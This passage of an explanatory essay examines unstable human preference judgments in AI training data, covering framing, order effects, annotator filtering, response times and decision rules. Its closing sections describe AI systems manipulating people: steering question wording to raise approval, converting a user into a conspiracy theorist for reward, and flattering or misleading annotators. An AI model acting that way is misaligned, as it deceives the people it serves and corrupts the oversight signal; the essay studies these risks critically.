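But Ghafouri and colleagues selected only cases where the ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the table doesn't show that 57% of annotators' answers are non-attitudes. Kirk and colleagues had looked at all the cases where someone's prompt received identical replies, usually from two closely related AI systems. The person's two ratings differed by 5.8 points on average, and by no more than 1 point in half of the cases. When different people rated the same reply to the same prompt, their highest and lowest ratings were 35 points apart on average.

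Neither set of cases is a good test of whether preferences last. After the first round of a PRISM conversation, people rated two replies from the same AI system at a time, so many of the 44 cases may be identical replies shown together on one screen, though the greeting with three ratings must have appeared on at least two screens. Someone who sees two identical replies together may rate one higher because they think they have to choose. Four of the published examples also include a rating of exactly 50, so some people may have left one slider in the middle.

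The sorting into types is also open to question. Ghafouri and colleagues found that all the cases involving greetings and other generic remarks were non-attitudes, and took this as evidence that their types reflect real differences. But they defined non-attitudes partly by whether the content gave people any plausible basis for a preference, so the result follows largely from the definition. They acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings.

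*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a better test of stability. People compared two replies and said whether one was "much better", "slightly better" or about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. Their preferences were more consistent when they had first called a reply "much better". Consistency was so low for "slightly better" that the researchers left those judgments out when they tested their models. This small result supports the usual inference that unstable answers show a weak preference.

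### Seven pairs of prompts

Nobody rated the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked at seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three pairs to be equivalent and, in each of the other four, judged one prompt to be more harmful. On the equivalent pairs, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. On the other four, people rated the less harmful prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 7.9% of paired ratings.

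In the most extreme case, one person rated one request for dangerous technical instructions 100 and another 0. The table shows the results for the three equivalent pairs.

| Subject of the pair | Average ratings | Differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| The education of a bank's executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Dangerous technical instructions | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

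Only the dangerous requests show much of a framing effect in the usual sense, with one wording rated about 15 points higher on average. For software, many people rated the two wordings very differently, but the differences went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, which could be random variation. Without knowing how often people would change their rating of an identical prompt, we can't tell how much of the 16.7% comes from the wording.

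Some of the pairs also weren't equivalent in the sense that description invariance requires. In the bank pair, one prompt asks which degrees are common among the bank's senior executives, and the other asks where its chief executive went to college. These are different questions, though equally harmless. In the software pair, one prompt rules out exploiting the weaknesses and the other asks for detailed steps, so a careful person might rate the second as more harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves advise developers that a valid pair shouldn't add or remove information.

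Embeddings can't guarantee this kind of equivalence, because two texts on the same subject can be similar but contain different requests. Li and colleagues increased this risk by having an AI system write 11 variants of each original prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and keeping up to two from each set. Some similar prompts may therefore differ in harmfulness by design.

Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded prompts. One pair showed a significant framing effect. Two participants (about 13%) gave ratings at least 15 points apart.

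Some evidence suggests that presentation affects ratings even when the words don't change. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), new annotators either read or listened to replies from PRISM. Readers gave about the same ratings as the original participants, while listeners gave ratings about 7 points higher. If every spoken reply gains the same 7 points, comparisons between two spoken replies won't change. But a developer who mixes ratings of spoken and written replies without recording which is which introduces hidden context.

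### Removing the less consistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. Both figures depend on a different measure of inconsistency from the ones above.

To measure consistency, the researchers grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as fairness or financial stability. They calculated how widely each person's ratings varied within a theme, then divided this by the variation expected from grouping that person's ratings at random. They counted the ratings as consistent if the ratio was low.

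This ratio doesn't measure whether people change their answers. One annotator might give every harmless question a 10 and every dangerous request a 90, whatever the theme. If each theme contains both kinds of prompt, this person's ratings vary widely within every theme, so their ratio is high. Another annotator might give every prompt about one theme a 10 and every prompt about another a 90, whatever the prompts ask for, so their ratio is zero. The filter would remove the first annotator and keep the second, even though only the first paid attention to what the prompts asked for.

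Real annotators are less extreme, and some high ratios may well come from erratic ratings. But PluriHarms deliberately includes prompts at many levels of harm, so we should often want ratings to vary within a theme.

The 13-point figure is the gap between two groups of annotators, not the effect of filtering. According to the body of the paper, annotators with below-median ratios gave ratings 13.19 points higher on average than those with above-median ratios. If the groups are the same size, removing the less consistent one raises the overall average by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

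The abstract's figure of 18.6% has a similar problem. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each of the 150 prompts and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from everyone, changed the verdict for 17 prompts (11%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The abstract probably adds these together to get 28 prompts, or 18.7%, but only the 17 changed because inconsistent annotators were removed.

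Even 11% would matter to a developer deciding which requests an AI system should refuse. But almost two-thirds of the prompts were meant to fall near the middle of the harm scale, so a modest shift can move many of them across the cutoff at 50. The change also doesn't show that the new verdicts are better. The more consistent annotators were stricter, so removing the others gives strict people's values more weight as well as removing any noise.

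### Noise, averaging and inattention

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the reply that developers already expect noisy answers and average them to remove the noise. But averaging removes only random errors, and it left a clear gap between the two dangerous requests. Developers could instead use a noise model that includes the effects of wording and order. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic to this, and think behavioural research can help developers choose which effects to include.

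Inattention could also explain some of the large differences. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that PluriHarms excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the rest handled clear-cut prompts sensibly. The low rate of large differences for the bank prompts supports them, since people whose attention wandered at random should have slipped there as often as anywhere else. But a harmless question about a bank is easier to judge at a glance than a technical request. The task typically took over an hour, so people could have passed the checks and still skimmed some of the harder prompts.

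A third reply is that the data must be good enough because RLHF works well in practice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the data's faults may be harmless in ordinary use, or that models may learn the right patterns despite them. The tests may also share the faults of the training data. If annotators rate a certain style of reply higher regardless of content, a model that has learned that style will do well when similar annotators evaluate it. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model, so their study can't show which explanation is right or whether filtering the annotators would produce a better model.

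## How should a learning system treat an unstable answer?

The best way to deal with an unstable answer is to find out what makes it change. Developers can do this by varying the wording and order on purpose, recording which version each person saw, and repeating some questions exactly. If they can't, they can give unstable answers less weight, look for other signs of how strong a preference is, or ask again. Sometimes the answers still conflict and the system has to act anyway.

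### Separating the preference from the question

Suppose a company pays people to choose between two replies, A and B. It uses two wordings of the instructions and shows the replies in both orders, which makes four versions of the question. The table shows how often people choose A in each version.

| | A shown first | A shown second |
|---|---|---|
| Wording that favours A | 87% | 79% |
| Wording that favours B | 67% | 52% |

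The simplest model adds the effects together on the log-odds scale:

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)} = m + fw + gs$$

Here $m$ is the margin. The wording adds $f$ when it favours A ($w = 1$) and subtracts $f$ when it favours B ($w = -1$). The order adds $g$ when A comes first ($s = 1$) and subtracts $g$ when A comes second ($s = -1$).

In log-odds, the four percentages are 1.90, 1.32, 0.71 and 0.08. Their average, 1.00, is the margin. The average is 1.61 for one wording and 0.39 for the other, and $f$ is half the difference, or 0.61. The same calculation for the two orders gives a $g$ of 0.30. If the company had used only the version in the top left of the table, it would have estimated a margin of 1.90, nearly twice as large.

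These estimates need a lot of data. With 50 answers to each version, each of the three numbers would have an error of about plus or minus 0.34, so the company couldn't be sure that order had any effect. Nobody will answer the same question 200 times, so developers would have to estimate the effects of wording and order from many people and let only the margin vary from person to person. That assumes the wording affects everyone equally, which may not be true of a word like "freedom".

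Repeating the exact question shows how much of the variation is noise. In the version where 52% chose A, about half of the people would change their answer on a repeat if they were all nearly indifferent. If only 10% changed their answer, most people would have to hold firm views on opposite sides.

Margins from this model are still relative to the noise, which may differ between questions. Adding the same reward to one option in each question can make the margins comparable. Suppose a £10 voucher raises that option's log-odds by 0.5 in one question and by 0.25 in another. If the voucher is worth the same to people in both, the second question's answers are twice as noisy. A margin of 1 is then worth about £20 in the first question and £40 in the second.

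Repeating 2,000 of 100,000 comparisons would add 2% to the cost of data collection and measure a flip rate of 23% to within about two percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating a small subset like this, though they say nobody yet knows how much checking is enough.

Repeating questions also helps estimate the highest accuracy a reward model could reach. In the three-day retest for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had first called a reply "much better" chose it again 74% of the time. If all these judgments were equally reliable, people gave their usual answer about 85% of the time, so even a perfect model would predict only about 85% of the judgments correctly. The study's reward model predicted 73% correctly, about 12 points below that limit. The limit is a rough estimate because it comes from only 46 repeated judgments.

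Developers who use AI systems as raters need to check for order effects too. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, offered a small language model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model still chose the larger sum 47–53% of the time. Its choices mostly followed the position of the options, which made it look undecided. Several larger models chose sensibly at least 95% of the time.

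This experiment tested a model's own choices, not its ratings of other replies, but the same remedy applies to ratings. If a rater always picks whichever reply comes first, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results gives a tie, which is correct because the rater's choices contain no information about the replies.

### Giving unstable answers less weight

Developers can also keep the answers they have and give the unstable ones less weight. During training, each judgment shifts the reward model's scores slightly towards agreeing with it. If developers halve that shift, the judgment counts half as much, and reducing it to zero is the same as discarding the judgment.

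A more refined method estimates a reliability $\beta$ for each annotator and puts it into the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose A's score is 2 higher than B's. A careful annotator with a $\beta$ of 1 picks A 88% of the time, and a distracted one with a $\beta$ of 0.25 picks it 62% of the time. If developers pool the two annotators' answers equally, they estimate a margin of about 1.1. If they know each annotator's $\beta$, they can recover the margin of 2 from either annotator's answers.

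This works if everyone has the same preferences and some people just express them less reliably. But a person who firmly disagrees with the others on half of the questions will look much like someone who answers at random, and will get a similarly low $\beta$.

Discarding doubtful labels can improve a model. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small AI model labelled training data for a larger one. On data about harmlessness, the larger model scored 72.3% when it learned from the 30% of labels in which the small model was most confident, and 67.4% when it learned from all of them. On a dataset that also covered helpfulness, the gain was only 1.8 points.

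The case for discarding unstable answers is weaker when the judgments come from people. Leaving out ties and "slightly better" judgments cut the data for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* from 821 judgments to 291. People had repeated their "slightly better" choices 59% of the time, compared with 74% for "much better", but that difference could be chance because there were only 75 repeated comparisons in total. A model trained only on clear preferences also has no examples of close calls, so it may predict a clear preference where people have almost none.

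Filtering can also change the majority opinion even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 out of 100 annotators think an AI system should answer a certain request and 40 think it should refuse. If developers remove half of the first group and a fifth of the second for inconsistency, 30 remain in favour of answering and 32 in favour of refusing.

Ghafouri and colleagues found a correlation of −0.65 between an annotator's inconsistency and their average rating of harm. Their measure of inconsistency has problems, but developers who filter annotators should check for a similar link. Recruiting a more consistent type of person probably wouldn't avoid the problem, since demographic, ideological and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency.

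Filtering out unstable answers would do the most harm on hard moral questions. The evenly balanced kidney cases got the least stable answers, so a system that learned only from stable answers would learn mainly from cases with an obvious choice. It would then have to guess about the cases where people most need help.

Keswani and colleagues also found that people who considered more features of the patients gave less stable answers. If developers counted these people's answers less, they would favour people with simple rules, such as always choosing the patient with more children. Part of the link between considering more features and giving unstable answers may be an artefact, because a model fitted to erratic answers tends to spread its weights over more features.

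Another option is to give more weight to a person's latest answers. This makes sense if people work out what they value as they go along, but not if they are getting tired. To find out which has happened, Keswani and colleagues suggest asking people for their reasons.

### Confidence and response times

When a preference is strong, choices contain little information about how strong it is. Suppose someone chooses A over B 99% of the time and C over D 99.9% of the time. If we ask each question 20 times, they will most likely never choose B or D, so the two preferences will look equally strong.

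Response times can distinguish the two pairs. In the drift-diffusion model, someone with a caution of 1 would take an average of 0.43 units of time to choose between A and B and 0.29 to choose between C and D, about a third less.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, used this idea in a system that repeatedly chooses which two options to show a person, in order to find the person's favourite. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the model implies that

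$$\frac{v}{a} = \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average decision time}}$$

where $v$ is the drift and $a$ is the person's caution. Quick and consistent choices therefore indicate a strong preference. Halving someone's caution also doubles the ratio, but this doesn't affect the ranking of one person's options as long as their caution stays the same.

In simulations based on three real-world datasets, the system made fewer mistakes about people's favourites when it used response times as well as choices. The improvement came mainly from strong preferences. Response times added little when preferences were weak, so they help least with answers that are unstable because the person only slightly prefers one option.

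Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, extended the approach to neural networks, which developers use as reward models. On a dataset of about 500,000 AI-generated images, their method estimated scores more accurately than one that used choices alone. However, they simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model. The test therefore shows that the method works if people behave as that model assumes, but it doesn't show whether they do.

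Response times might also help when a lukewarm majority outvotes a minority with much more at stake. Suppose 80% of people prefer A with a drift of 0.5 and 20% prefer B with a drift of 3. If everyone has a caution of 1, about 59% will choose A, although the average drift favours B by 0.2. Those who prefer B will decide in a little over a third of the time the others take.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proved that a method that gives more weight to fast choices can recover the average preference in a case like this, even if each anonymous person makes only one choice. The method also did well on real choices between money now and money later. But the proof assumes that everyone is equally cautious, so if the minority are just hasty people, the method will overestimate how strongly they feel.

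*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a related proof about reward models that must adapt to new people. Choices alone aren't always enough for a model to adapt, but choices and response times together are, again if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

Response times did not help, however, in a test with real judgments of AI replies. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on a dataset from 227 annotators, treating faster choices as stronger preferences. They compared each response time only with others from the same annotator, since some people are faster than others. The annotators also had to grade and justify their choices, so the recorded times probably included a lot of work unrelated to the strength of the preference.

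Kaufmann and colleagues had more success with other signals. When they used annotators' own ratings of their preferences as slight or clear, accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by 0.6 points, which could be chance. When they used agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair, it rose by 3.0 points. But agreement is expensive to collect, and it measures how many people share a preference rather than how strongly each person holds it.

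Developers might as well record response times, since this takes almost no effort, but they shouldn't yet rely on them for long written replies. Li, Zhang and colleagues warn that online workers may be distracted, so a slow answer could just mean that someone was doing something else.

### When is another question worth asking?

Asking the same question again helps if the person's errors are independent. Suppose each answer has a 70% chance of matching what the person would choose on reflection. The majority of three independent answers will match it 78% of the time. But if the wording causes the errors, all three answers may be wrong in the same way, and the person will seem more certain than they are.

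A follow-up question should therefore change whatever might have made the answer unstable. If the person answered before reading both options, they need more time. If the description left out half of the outcomes, they need a complete description, like those that shrank the framing effect in DeKay's experiment. If they have heard only one side's arguments, they need to hear the other side's too, and the developer should vary which side comes last.

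Asking a question again can influence the answer, because someone who sees "Are you sure?" may infer that their first answer was wrong. Developers can reduce this problem by choosing which questions to repeat at random, regardless of the answers, and telling people that they do so.

Whether to ask at all depends on what a mistake would cost. Let $q_0$ be the chance of choosing correctly now, $q_1$ the chance after asking, $L$ the cost of a wrong choice and $c$ the cost of asking. Another question is worthwhile if

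$$(q_1-q_0)L > c$$

Suppose a music app is 70% sure which of two songs a person wants, and asking two more questions would make it 78% sure. If the wrong song causes the equivalent of two minutes of annoyance, the questions save about 10 seconds on average. They aren't worth asking if answering both takes 20 seconds.

Now suppose the choice is between surgery and radiation, and the wrong treatment would shorten the patient's life by a year. The same improvement in accuracy is then worth about a month of life. The doctor should ask again, unless the delay would let the cancer spread. Another reason to ask again is that an operation can't be reversed, unlike a wrong song, which a listener can skip. A patient who waits can still choose surgery next week.

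High stakes alone don't justify another question, though. If the patient values the two treatments almost equally, $L$ is small because neither choice would be much of a mistake. It therefore matters whether an unstable answer comes from a small margin or from the wording, since a patient whose answer follows the wording may lose a great deal if the system picks the wrong treatment.

Developers often don't know which conditions improve people's judgment. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that researchers should run experiments to find out before powerful AI systems depend on the results. They were especially interested in debate, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides which is right.

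Researchers can test whether debate works by having people play the AI systems. For example, two physicists could argue for different answers to a physics problem in front of a judge who knows little physics. If the judge usually picks the correct answer, debate works at least in that setting. Researchers could also compare different instructions for judges or ways of training them. Questions of value are harder to test because they have no agreed answer to check against. Researchers would need a substitute, such as whether people still stand by their answer after hearing more arguments.

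### Acting while the answers still conflict

If the conflict remains, a system can store a separate estimate for each frame instead of averaging them. Suppose an AI assistant manages a woman's savings, and her ratings of four options depend on whether it describes possible gains or possible losses:

| Option | Gains described | Losses described |
|---|---|---|
| Put everything in shares | 9 | 2 |
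| Put everything in bonds | 4 | 8 |
| Split the money | 7 | 6 |
| Leave it where it is | 5 | 5 |

Her preference between shares and bonds changes with the description, but under both descriptions she prefers splitting the money to leaving it alone. The assistant can therefore split it without deciding which description brings out her real preference. It also doesn't need to assume that a 7 in one column means the same as a 7 in the other, as it would if it averaged the scores.

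In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) propose a similar rule for cases where a person's preferences may change over time. Under this rule, a system may follow a plan only if every version of the person's preferences rates the plan at least as highly as doing nothing.

The rule's weakness is that it can require the system to do nothing. If the woman couldn't split her money, shares would fail the rule when the assistant described losses and bonds would fail it when the assistant described gains, so the money would stay where it was. Doing nothing may be fine for savings, but not for a patient with cancer. Bernheim and Rangel's rule similarly left surgery and radiation unranked.

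Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) was an early proposal for handling conflicts like this. In it, a powerful AI system would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The system would act only where these predicted wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky used the word "spread" for wishes that are hard to predict. For example, someone might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things the system can't work out today. He used "muddle" for wishes that contradict themselves, as when someone would want a banana if they didn't have one but wouldn't want it if they did. The lung-cancer patient could have both problems. They might choose different treatments depending on how they thought the choice over, and they might regret whichever one they got. Better predictions could reduce some of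 the spread, but not the muddle.

Carroll and colleagues group coherent extrapolated volition with other proposals that privilege one version of people's preferences. They object that somebody still has to decide which version is right. They also note that a system pursuing those preferences could change the person into someone who no longer has them.

Often the system can show the person the conflict and let them decide. An assistant could tell the woman that she favours shares when she thinks about gains and bonds when she thinks about losses, and ask what she wants to do. It can't do this for a thousand small decisions a day, so it would have to save such questions for decisions where a mistake would be serious.

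### Systems that influence the answers

If a system chooses how to ask a question, it can influence the answer. In the example with four versions, choosing the wording and order could raise approval of reply A from 52% to 87% without making the reply any better. If training rewards approval, it will reinforce whatever wording gets more of it, even if nobody programs the system to do this.

Carroll and colleagues studied a more extreme version of this problem, in which a system can change what people want. In one example, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first showing, and the system loses 100 points. But that showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one earns 100 points. If the system tries to maximise the total of Bob's satisfaction at each moment over three or more steps, it will convert him, although he didn't want that at the start.

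If a system judged everything by Bob's original preferences, a Bob who already believed in conspiracies could never escape them, because the system would keep steering him back. Carroll and colleagues compared eight goals for such a system and found that each one either rewarded influence people might not want or was too cautious to be practical. Making the system plan only one step ahead isn't enough either, since clickbait works immediately and does its damage later.

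They suggest that ordinary RLHF most resembles judging the result by the person's final preferences. Annotators rate a reply after reading it, so a system can earn a higher rating by flattering or misleading them.

The problem is easier to limit for wording and order. Developers can choose both at random, or give the choice to someone who doesn't benefit from the answer. They can also reward the system for the estimated margin instead of the raw approval rate. In the example, the system would then get credit for a margin of 1.00 whichever version it preferred. These measures don't prevent other kinds of influence, such as leaving out an inconvenient fact or asking when the person is tired.

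Developers can also influence answers, sometimes deliberately. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the assumptions of the system that would learn from them. Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle, which lost a point for each move and gained points for collecting coins and reaching its destination. People can judge a route by the points scored so far, or by how close the vehicle's decisions were to the best possible ones, even if most of the points would come later.

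When the researchers displayed the relevant number beside each route, people's choices fitted the intended method significantly better. Training people to use a method also improved the fit. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects for some methods in some settings. But when people trained on the delivery task moved to a new task, only those who had learned to count points still followed their method significantly more closely than untrained people did. The researchers suspect that learning the other method, which is harder to apply, tired people out.

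A better fit didn't always help the system learn. The system more often learned to drive nearly perfectly when people could see the numbers. Training people to judge decisions also helped, but the system learned comparatively poorly from people trained to count points.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to change how people expressed their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. They could check this because they had taught everyone the same scoring rules. Developers have no such rules when they ask people whether a reply is fair or a joke is offensive. If developers train annotators until their answers stop changing, the annotators may only have learned to give the answers the developers wanted.
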